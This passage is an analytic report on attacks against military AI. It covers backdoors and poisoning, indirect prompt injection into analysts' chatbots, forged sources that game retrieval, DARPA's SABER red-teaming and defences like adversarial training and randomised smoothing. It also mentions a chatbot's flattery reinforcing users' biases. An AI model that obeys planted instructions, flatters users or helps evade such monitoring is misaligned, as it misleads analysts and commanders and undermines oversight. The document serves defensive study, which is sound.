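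No government or research body appears to have publicly confirmed the poisoning of a military model in service. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild", and their scans of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it covers only models that outsiders can download, and the victim of a backdoor would have nothing to report if nobody had used its trigger yet.

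## False inputs to language models and decision-support systems

An attacker who poisons training data has to act before training begins, but a decision-support system reads new material every day it is in use, such as sensor reports, intercepted messages and web pages. Someone who can plant a false item in this material can mislead the system without altering the model, and sometimes without any technical skill.

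### How outside text reaches the model

Militaries and intelligence services manage some of their data sources themselves, including satellites, radar and intercepts. But decision-support systems generally work better with more data, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains, so their owners tend to add commercial and open-source information that outsiders produce.

The software combines these sources by turning each item into a record of what was seen, where and when, and then matching records that seem to concern the same object. Suppose a radar detects a ship, a radio beacon gives its name, a port database supplies its cargo manifest, and a news site links its owner to a weapons programme. The radar echo would be hard to fake, but it doesn't show what the ship is carrying. Any conclusion about the cargo depends on the database and the news site, which are the easiest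 of the four to falsify.

A language model usually gets such material through retrieval. The software splits documents into passages, and a second model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and measures how well each passage matches it, often with

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the list for the question, d is the list for the passage, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The software copies the question and the best-matching passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from the passages.

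This formula doesn't measure whether a passage is true. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for a certain ship and one for nuclear cargo. The question "Is the ship carrying nuclear parts?" becomes (1, 1). The genuine manifest, which lists machine tools, is (1, 0) and scores 0.71. A forged article about the ship's nuclear cargo is (1, 1) and scores 1. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but if the forger can guess the question, the forgery still has an advantage over an honest document written for another purpose.

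### GenAI.mil and Maven

GenAI.mil, the US Department of Defense's portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The department announced the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

The portal grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million by mid-June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. It had almost 1.7 million users in early July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and more than 2 million in one week in September, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. These counts may not measure the same thing, because only Constantin describes the figure as daily users. The department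 has about three million civilian and military personnel, so the September figure suggests that roughly two thirds of them used the portal that week.

Much of the work is administrative. Officials have boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A department task force also builds agents, programs in which a language model carries out a series of steps, on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven. The task force's leader claims that one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 and that another cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*).

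GenAI.mil also gives the models access to the department's own files. An official told a Google conference that the portal was meant to bring models to existing data, including repositories that users could not previously search effectively, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). His office's wider data programme covers 800 sources. The portal's version of ChatGPT can search an offline collection and cite what it finds, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a newsletter essay hostile to the whole programme. An offline collection prevents an attacker from changing a web page just before an analyst looks at it, but a false page already in the collection stays there until somebody removes it.

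Maven is closer to the use of force. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, during the war in Iran, satellite and signals intelligence data flowed into contractors' software, and Claude sifted it to flag potential targets. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. Savage Minds reports that the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and removed its products from national security systems. Changing supplier would not remove the weakness, because other language models also receive instructions and source material as a single stream of text.

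### Hidden instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document, image or web page for someone's AI assistant to read. ExecutiveGov describes one experiment in which this made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which it gave researchers control of a smart home system.

The leak required an assistant that followed the wrong instruction, had access to private files and could send data out. Sending data out of a closed military network is harder, so an attacker would find it difficult to steal anything, but they could still corrupt a summary. If a captured document contains a hidden instruction to leave out every mention of a bridge, an analyst who reads only the summary will not know that the bridge was in the document.

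If data can leak from an AI assistant, the assistant may reveal more than any single stolen file would. MeriTalk relays a hypothetical example from a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, in which an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans could work out which units would struggle over the next 60 days, even though no document contained that assessment.

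These experiments show that prompt injection can work on widely used products, but they do not show how often. A military buyer would need success rates with and without defences, and would also need to know how many attempts an attacker can make. If each planted passage that the model reads succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n passages succeeds is

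1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each passage has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who gets 100 passages into the model's input has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks lowers this to about 10 per cent. The attacker can get back to 63 per cent by planting 1,000 passages, which cost almost nothing to produce.

The formula probably overstates the attacker's chances, because a wording that fails once is likely to fail again. Each failure also gives the defender an opportunity to notice the attack. A low success rate is therefore much more reassuring if someone examines the blocked attempts and traces their source.

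An attacker can also test attacks on a commercial model first, which is hardly possible with a reconnaissance camera. A former senior US official told CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. If so, an opponent could buy access to the public version and keep rewriting an instruction until it works. The same instruction might fail on the military version, which may have different filters, but it would be a much better starting point than guesswork.

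Limiting what an assistant can read or do helps even when the model is easy to fool. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated collection of approved guidance, which leaves outsiders little opportunity to plant anything. An assistant for intelligence analysts cannot work this way because it has to read what the enemy has written. Its owners can still prevent it from sending messages or changing records without permission, though this is less convenient because the analyst then has to do those jobs.

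### False documents and copied claims

A forged shipping record can mislead a language model without containing a hidden instruction. The model summarises the false content faithfully, and a filter that looks for commands does not detect it. A Homeland Security Newswire article predicts that adversaries will attack military data in this way, and notes that AI can produce synthetic images, forged documents and disinformation in bulk. The one military case it cites, a US intelligence report on a Chinese ship, was an error rather than an attack, as far as has been reported.

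The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known attempt to feed propaganda to language models. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's pages, according to ExecutiveGov.

A citation is weak evidence that the Pravda network has influenced a chatbot. The chatbot may cite a page to rebut it, or for an accurate detail the page copied from elsewhere. The results of such studies also depend heavily on the questions researchers ask. A chatbot asked about an invented story that only Pravda sites carry has nothing else to retrieve, whereas one asked about the main events of the war in Ukraine can retrieve thousands of other pages. One study could therefore find a large effect and another almost none, even if both tested the same chatbots on the same day.

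Intelligence questions are often about obscure subjects. Few pages discuss the cargo of one freighter, so a handful of false ones might make up most of what the software retrieves. Evidence that propaganda rarely affects answers to ordinary questions would therefore only partly reassure a military user.

A network of sites also makes one claim look like several independent reports. Suppose analysts initially see one chance in 1,000 that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, and that a report of such cargo is ten times as likely if the parts are on board as if they are not. One report raises the probability to about 1 per cent. Three independent reports raise it to about 50 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by ten. If three sites copied the claim from one source, they amount to a single report and the probability should stay at about 1 per cent, but software that treats them as independent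 would put it at about 50 per cent.

Exact copies of a false claim are easy to detect, but a language model can reword the claim for every site. The defender then has to find out where each site got its information, which is slower and may turn up nothing. Even a single report is not evidence for a claim if an enemy would have published it whether or not it was true.

### The Chinese vessel

The most serious publicly reported case of a chatbot misleading a military appears to have been an accident. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, which falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

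The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot about the ship's manifest, using intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open-source information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report and sent it out.

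The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes an intelligence report that was formatted like any other and that commanders treated as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

Much about the case is still unknown. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) notes that nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date, and that CNN could not identify the AI model or the real cargo. Homeland Security Newswire writes that analysts believed the parts were going to Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, says CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch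 did not respond to CNN's questions.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but there is too little public evidence to judge that claim. Later accounts, such as *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it, so the case still rests on CNN's four anonymous sources.

If those sources are right, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The analyst could see that the answer came from a chatbot, but once it was in the standard format, commanders had no easy way to tell that software had supplied the central claim. An attacker could seek the same result by getting a false document into something that one analyst's chatbot reads, without access to a command network or a commander. However, the attacker could not choose the question or be sure that anyone would act on the answer.

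A planted document could also be harder to catch than this error. According to Perfil, officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies in how the report identified the cargo. That check worked because the chatbot had misread the data. If someone had forged the manifest, the same check would have confirmed the report. The reviewers would have needed a source that the forger had no access to, such as photographs of the ship being loaded.

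### What human reviewers catch

People were involved at every stage of the vessel case. The analyst who had the manifest missed the error, and so did the commanders who began preparing the operation. Officials caught it after looking at the underlying intelligence.

Experiments suggest why the first readers might have missed it. A January study by researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results (Defense One, 2026). They relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A February paper from Princeton found that a popular chatbot's flattery gave users false confidence and reinforced their biases. An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks a leading question about it could easily get an answer that strengthens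 the suspicion.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to trained analysts. An analyst whose mistake could get people killed may check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment, or less carefully if a commander is waiting. CNN's sources suspected that pressure to produce intelligence quickly was making mistakes more likely. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of them also said younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are impressions, and nobody has said how many errors reviewers catch.

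Reviewers have little guidance from the rules. US agencies use different tools under different safety standards, and no single standard exists for verifying what the tools produce, according to Hindustan Times. Another of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or fire on friendly troops. If a report must show which claims came from a model and link each one to its source, a reviewer can at least decide where to look. Few reviewers will follow every link, so they should probably start with reports that could lead to the use of force.

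Reviewers can also miss false information that comes from outdated data rather than from an attacker or a chatbot. A US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people. Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school, according to preliminary findings cited by Air Force Times. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who said that people were responsible, although critics had quickly blamed AI.

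The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports comments on the strike by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Maven project. He said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. An order to verify every target achieves little if too few people know how to do it.

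The speed of the campaign adds to the problem. The targeting cell in the US Army's exercises had 20 people. If a cell that size had spent a 12-hour shift only checking the first day's 1,000 targets, it would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time for each target. Planners had probably prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war, so the checks may have taken much longer. But 14 minutes may not be enough to find out whether a building on an old list is now a school.

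AI agents make the timing of review even more important. Army Cyber Command is building teams of them to run, defend and attack networks. In October 2026 its commander said that all their work still had a human in the loop but that the command was deciding which tasks they could do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also said that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A daily review can catch poor work, but it comes too late if an agent has obeyed a planted instruction that morning and opened a network to an intruder. To prevent that, a person would have to approve the change before the agent made it, which would lose some of the speed the command wants from its agents.

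## Testing and hardening a military system

Reviewers can catch individual errors, but to find out how often an attack would succeed, somebody has to attack the system. Armed forces already do this with their computer networks. A red team tries to break into its own side's network to find weaknesses, then reports what it managed to do. In 2025, DARPA, the US Department of Defense's agency for high-risk research, said the department had no well-developed way to do the same for machine learning on the battlefield, and started a programme to create one.

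### GARD and SABER

DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, focused on defences. Its researchers released Armory, free software for running the same attacks against many defences, and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in everyday scenes. Both made laboratory comparisons easier, but researchers could not use them to find out what an enemy might do to a particular vehicle or drone.

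In its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA argues that most published attacks assume full access to the model's weights and complete control of its inputs. They therefore give only an upper limit on what would work in war. SABER's red team will attack two kinds of machine that could enter service within one to three years, a self-driving ground vehicle and a rotary-wing drone. The programme covers models that classify or locate objects and excludes language models, so its results will be of little use for judging analysts' chatbots.

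The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". Bastian's (2025) slides for bidders show eight places where an attacker could interfere. An attacker could:

- stage scenes that end up in the training data
- tamper with a sensor
- corrupt the link between the sensor and the database
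- break into the database
- alter the model itself
- degrade the data that reaches the deployed model
- probe the model to extract information
- put a trigger or an adversarial patch where the sensor will see it

The red team can also combine these. It might hack in to steal the weights and then print a patch computed from them, which would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one.

### Mission, acceptable error and access

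A test has to start with the mission, because an error that ruins one mission may not matter in another. In SABER, DARPA will measure the average speed of a ground vehicle crossing rough terrain to a goal, and the number of reconnaissance and strike missions that drones complete. A ministry buying such a vehicle would also need to set a limit on acceptable error, for example that the vehicle must reach its goal within an hour in at least nine runs out of ten, even under attack.

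That limit determines how many runs the test needs. If a vehicle fails in 10 per cent of runs, it has just under a 5 per cent chance of completing 29 in a row. Testers who want to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 10 per cent therefore need at least 29 runs without a failure. For a limit of 1 per cent, they need 299. Each SABER experiment lasts about a week, and the red team will want to try several attacks, so the programme is unlikely to show that any one attack fails 99 times out of 100.

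Next, the testers choose what the attackers may know. In the call for bids, DARPA rules out giving the red team passwords, planted backdoors or model weights in advance. But in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) for bidders, it says it will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Grey-box means partial knowledge, and hidden-box presumably means the attacker cannot query the model. Both statements can be true if the red team starts with no privileged access and DARPA releases information in stages.

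Testing the same attack at every level of attacker access would show how much secrecy protects a real military model, which RAND's experiment on small public images could not show. If a patch stops the vehicle in nine runs out of ten when the attackers have the weights and in one out of ten when they don't, the department should spend its money on guarding the weights. If the two rates are close, secrecy offers little protection and the model itself needs hardening.

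### From the image file to the test range

It makes sense to attack image files first because this takes only computing time. If a white-box attack fails even when the red team can edit the file, a printed version of the same pattern is unlikely to work outdoors, and the team can use its week on the range for other tests.

The digital test should still include the faults of a real sensor. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted published adversarial patches onto photographs and then added three kinds of noise. A small classifier, ResNet-18, got 76 per cent of clean images right, 30 per cent with a patch, and only 2 to 3 per cent with both a patch and noise. The paper gives no figure for noise alone, which may account for much of the second drop. However, the patches' success rate, measured separately, also rose from 46 to about 78 per cent when noise was added. In the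 drone studies, distance blurred the patches and made them useless, but the higher success rate with noise means testers can't assume that poor images always help the defender.

The next step is physical testing, for which SABER plans eight field experiments. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle for the ground vehicle and four to West Point for the drones. The ground vehicle and the drones each get a nine-month exercise. The red team attacks with existing methods in the first month to set a baseline, then with new ones in months three, six and nine. The ground vehicle will probably carry cameras, a thermal sensor, GPS, lidar and radar, while the drones have only cameras and perhaps a thermal sensor. Bastian notes in his slides that the ground vehicle follows predictable paths but that drones can approach from any direction. The red team can therefore put a patch where the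 ground vehicle has to pass and will see it from a known angle, but against a drone it would need a pattern that works from all sides.

Before SABER, militaries had already attacked their own autonomous vehicles in a field trial in South Australia in late 2023. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports that Australian scientists simulated attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles through electronic warfare, optical sensors and navigation signals. A Pentagon official called this "rigorous red teaming", but the article gives no results and mentions no attack computed against a model. Blinding a camera or jamming GPS would also hamper a vehicle with a human driver, so such a trial may show little about weaknesses specific to machine learning.

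### Measuring the effect on the mission

A drop in a detector's accuracy may or may not matter to the mission. The ground vehicle could fail to recognise a rock in a third of its camera frames and still steer around it, because it recognised the rock in the other two thirds. It could also misread one patch of grass as a wall and stop. DARPA therefore measures what happens to the whole machine. It will score the red team with

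E = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If the vehicle averages 5 metres a second normally and 4 under attack, P is 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters. DARPA wants E to rise 10 per cent above its baseline by month three, 20 per cent by month six and 40 per cent by month nine.

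The red team could meet these targets without doing any more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal and the baseline attack has P = 0.8, T = 0.5 and C = 0.5, so that E is about 1.67. To raise E by 40 per cent, to 2.33, the red team could slow the vehicle to 29 per cent of its normal speed with time and cost unchanged. It could also leave the vehicle at 80 per cent of its normal speed and cut the time and cost by slightly more than half. With equal weights, an attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect would score 3, higher than either of these. DARPA can largely avoid this problem by giving P most of the weight, and it plans to adjust the weights for each exercise. Anyone who uses the results should still ask for P separately.

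Bastian also proposes 1/E as a rough measure of the risk to the system. But 1/E falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a low value would mean a high risk.

Average speed is a coarse measure too. A vehicle that drives slightly slower all the way scores the same as one that stops in the open for ten minutes, if both arrive at the same time, but the one that stops is a much easier target. DARPA also intends to test how noticeable the attacks are and to account for the decisions of a human supervisor, who might see the vehicle stop and take over.

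DARPA's scope rules limit what its SABER program can show about priorities. The red team may hack into the vehicle to change its model's weights, but attacks that bypass the machine-learning components, such as taking over the steering directly, are out of scope. SABER can therefore show how much harm an enemy could do by attacking a model, but not whether the same enemy would achieve more by jamming the vehicle's radio or shooting at the vehicle. That comparison would require two red teams with the same budget, only one of them restricted to attacking the model.

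### Results by October 2026

DARPA's *SABER* page still described the operational risks of military AI as "largely unknown" in January 2026. The field experiments had not yet begun. DARPA had hoped to start in November 2025, but the contracts came later. It awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's award notice (2026), and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million in the same month, according to BidPulsar's listing of the contract. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company. There may be other contractors.

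If the programme's 24 months began in February 2026, the first, second and third ground experiments were due in June, August and November. The drone exercise would start in March 2027, and the programme would end in January 2028. At most two of the eight experiments should therefore have taken place by early October 2026, and DARPA does not appear to have published results from either.

The program may never publish many results, because taking part in its field experiments requires a Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. Outsiders will therefore be able to infer little from a lack of published results, even after the exercises have finished. For now, the public evidence consists mainly of RAND's jeep flights and a few academic trials, so DARPA's description remains accurate for anyone without a clearance.

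The ground vehicles SABER is attacking could reach soldiers before the red team has finished if they come from RACER, a DARPA programme on off-road autonomy. One bidder assumed in a question that the vehicle would come from there, and DARPA did not correct this. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which four RACER vehicles moved and detected simulated targets on their own, while a person had to approve any shot. The testers considered the vehicles ready for use.

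### Repair and retest

SABER will look for vulnerabilities but will not fix them. DARPA told bidders that it was not interested in defence. The red team will tell the machines' developers what it finds, but the developers will need their own money and time to fix the problems.

After a repair, testers should repeat the original attack, measure how much the repair has reduced the system's performance on ordinary inputs, and have a red team that knows about the repair design a new attack. The new attack is needed because repeating the original shows only whether the model can handle that one, and new attacks have quickly overcome most published defences.

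The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, recommends linking red teaming closely with testing. It suggests that engineers train models on the weaknesses a red team discovers and that testers then check the result. Because nobody can try every possible backdoor trigger, it also suggests that testers plant a backdoor of their own and see whether the monitoring software detects the model's misbehaviour. This tests the monitor but doesn't show whether the model already contains a backdoor.

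The department already requires autonomous weapons under its oversight to be tested against enemy action. According to the National Academies, a January 2023 directive makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that these weapons have met standards for realistic testing, including "potential adversary action". DARPA hopes to hand SABER's methods to the Director's office, which has since lost staff.

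### What defences stop and what they cost

A developer who has to fix a weakness can choose among several defences, which differ in what they stop and what they cost.

| Defence | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Attacks similar to those used in training | Much more computing, and often some accuracy |
| Patch detection | Patches similar to known ones | False alarms |
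| Shuffling pixels | Attacks computed without the secret order | 20 per cent of accuracy in RAND's test |
| Rescaling images | Patches that work only at certain sizes | Several models to run, and more false alarms |
| Spare models | Continued use of stolen weights | Weaker models, because each learns from less data |
| Quick retraining | Attacks the defender has noticed | No protection until then |
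| Randomised smoothing | Very small changes of any kind | Hundreds or thousands of runs for each image |

Adversarial training is the usual way to harden a model. At each training step, a program computes an attack on the model as it currently stands, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the attacked example right. Formally, it looks for the weights w that minimise the average over the training data of

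max L(w, x + δ)

where L is the loss, x is an image and δ is the most damaging change within a set limit. If each attack takes ten steps, a training step needs about 11 passes through the network instead of one.

The limit on δ determines which attacks the model learns to resist. A model trained against tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when a patch completely changes a few hundred pixels. Raff and colleagues cite earlier researchers who pointed out that real attackers need not respect such limits. Engineers can train on patches instead, and Kumar and Agarwal mention one such method that did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Since the defence does not always reduce accuracy, a ministry should measure the loss for its own model before rejecting it.

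A different type of network may also help. In Kumar and Agarwal's tests, a vision transformer, which compares all parts of an image with one another, got 85 per cent of clean images right, 83 per cent with a patch and at least 63 per cent with a patch and noise. However, the patches were made to attack three other networks, so the transformer may have resisted them only because they transferred badly. An attacker with the transformer's weights could compute a better patch.

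#### Detecting and masking patches

Patch detection leaves the main model unchanged and adds a second model that looks for suspicious patterns. In Kumar and Agarwal's study, the best combinations reached about 99 per cent accuracy on patches of the design used in training, but an opponent would presumably avoid a published design. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, false alarms would be a problem if attacks are rare. If one image tile in 10,000 contains a patch and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, analysts would get about 100 false alarms for each real patch.

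Other programs try to remove a patch's influence without identifying the patch. PatchCleanser, which Kumar and Agarwal list among existing defences, covers different parts of the image with a blank mask and compares the model's predictions. A mask that covers the whole patch stops it from affecting the prediction. This works if the patch is small compared with the object, but on a jeep seen from above, a mask large enough to cover a two-metre patch would also hide much of the jeep.

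#### Changing the input

Scrambling an image's pixels in a secret order disrupts the model as well as the attack, because networks like RAND's recognise objects from patterns of neighbouring pixels. Zhang and colleagues report losing 20 per cent of accuracy from an original 73 per cent, but don't say whether they mean 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original, so the model was left with either 53 or about 58 per cent. Both losses are well above the 8.6 points that Raff and colleagues' formula allowed in the example where missing a launcher did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The order must also stay secret, which is difficult if every drone carries a copy.

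RAND also suggests enlarging and shrinking each image before it goes to the model. Blue would keep separate models for several sizes of vehicle and combine their outputs. A patch that fools one model is unlikely to fool all of them, and if the outputs differ, a person can look at the image. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the patch worked well when it was more than about 47 pixels wide and very rarely when it was under 28, so halving the image size could have stopped it in many cases. Halving the image also shrinks the vehicle, so Blue needs a model that can still recognise it. Using more models also produces more false alarms. If four models each raise one on 1 per cent of empty tiles, independently of one another, about 4 per cent of those tiles will have at least one.

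If several models are too expensive, Zhang and colleagues advise Blue to invest in one that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible size. Red would then need a much larger patch, and Blue's aircraft could stay further away.

#### Spare models

A defender can train spare models, each on part of the data, and use them to replace a model whose weights an adversary has stolen. But when RAND split its data among three models, accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent.

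RAND's figures imply that splitting the training data to build spare models improves accuracy under attack, on average, only if Red is more than 70 per cent likely to steal the weights. A single model whose weights Red has stolen keeps 8 per cent accuracy under attack. If Blue swaps in a spare in time, it gets about 11 per cent, a gain of 3 points. If Red never steals the weights, splitting the data lowers Blue's accuracy by 7 points. Smaller training sets also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which this estimate ignores, so the case for spares is even weaker. All these figures come from a small classifier that attacks almost completely defeated, so the threshold for a real detector could be quite different. A military with plenty of data would also lose less accuracy by splitting it.

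#### Quick retraining

Quick retraining, which worked in RAND's radar simulation, takes few resources because Blue, the defender, retrains only when an attack occurs. But Blue has to notice the attack first, which could take much longer than retraining.

Suppose Red hides a launcher in one of every 10,000 image tiles, and analysts check 100 randomly chosen unflagged tiles a day. They will take 100 days on average to reach a tile with a hidden launcher, and they still have to recognise it. Checking 1,000 tiles a day cuts the average wait to ten days. That saves 90 days, much more than developing the fix a week faster would.

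Retraining a model on scenes that the red team has staged can also poison it. SABER's exercises include a working system for retraining models, and DARPA says it will test poisoned data. However, DARPA doesn't guarantee that the developers will train on everything the red team plants.

### The guarantee from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee against small changes, which adversarial training does not. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. A very small change to the original image hardly alters the range of noisy copies, so it can't change many of the answers.

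Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed value falls below that point 90 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

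R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. Turning one black pixel white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, so the size is √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the radius. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 colour values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, its size is about 43, or 68 times R.

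Adding more noise increases R only while the model can still recognise the picture. To cover that patch with the same vote shares, σ would have to be about 34, which is 34 times the full range from black to white, and no model could recognise anything in an image with that much noise.

A patch outside the radius may still fail to fool the model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Nor does the guarantee cover every invisible attack. An invisible change of 0.007 to each colour value in an image 224 pixels wide and high has a total size of about 2.7, four times R. Smoothing is therefore suited to defending against an intruder who can edit files and makes only extremely small changes, a threat that seems rare in practice.

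Classifying many noisy copies of each image is also slow. With 1,000 copies of each frame at 30 frames a second, the program has to run the model 30,000 times a second, which a drone's small computer probably couldn't manage. A ground station that checks a few important images could.

### The Pentagon's guide to AI cybersecurity

Most of the US Department of Defense's written advice concerns intruders in its networks rather than adversarial patterns on vehicles. The second version of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, issued in July 2025, adapts the department's ordinary security procedures to machine learning (US Department of Defense, 2025). It advises programme offices to restrict who can change training data, record its source, check the model for tampering, and hold suppliers to the department's own security standards. These measures make poisoning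 and theft of the model's weights less likely without reducing the model's accuracy.

The guide also sets out a cycle of testing and repair. Technicians scan the computers and software around a model for known flaws and fix any serious ones. Data scientists then retest the model, because these fixes can change how it behaves. If a serious flaw remains, the responsible official can refuse to authorise the system, or approve it with a written justification and a plan for dealing with the flaw.

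Such scans find flaws that are already catalogued, such as an outdated software library. They would not reveal that a detector misses vehicles with a certain pattern on the roof. The department needs realistic field tests to find that kind of flaw. The guide calls for testing in contested conditions or in simulation to check for supply-chain threats, but it leaves the methods to other offices. It also sets no performance standards for AI systems, so a programme office has to decide how many errors under attack are acceptable.

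The department describes the guide as best practice and guidance on tailoring security measures. The department's systems still need a security assessment and authorisation, but each organisation chooses which of the additional measures suit its system and how much risk it will accept. In September 2025, the department, renamed the Department of War, announced a five-phase approach to managing cybersecurity risk in general (Department of War, 2025). The guide relies heavily on the older procedures, so parts of it will probably need rewriting.

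The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, which would include Maven, but the department asks organisations to use it in their annual security reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade a system. If the ban on Anthropic's products stands, Maven's language model will have to be replaced, and that would be a good time to test the new version with attacks before analysts start to rely on it.

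## Ranking adversarial attacks against decoys, jamming, hacking and ordinary failure

A red team can measure how often an attack on a model succeeds. A ministry dividing a budget also needs to know how often an enemy would try the attack, and what the same money would achieve against decoys, jamming, hacking and ordinary breakdowns. Much of the public evidence comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. It gives a fairly good picture of the methods armies try, but much less information about whether those methods work.

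### Tyres and zebra stripes

In 2023, satellite photographs showed tyres lying across the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that the US military had confirmed the purpose. Its source was Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, who claimed less than the headline did. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she was explaining why soldiers need to be able to retrain models quickly, and she gave tyres as a "classic unclassified example". If someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In that passage she did not mention Russia or any missile, or claim that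 tyres had saved an aircraft.

The explanation is still plausible. Ukraine had begun to receive Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which find their targets with an infrared camera in the last stage of flight. As The War Zone explains, such a seeker compares the camera's view with images loaded before launch, so radio jamming does not affect it, but a changed outline might. However, software can match images without machine learning, so even if tyres did fool a Storm Shadow, that might not be much evidence about attacks on trained models.

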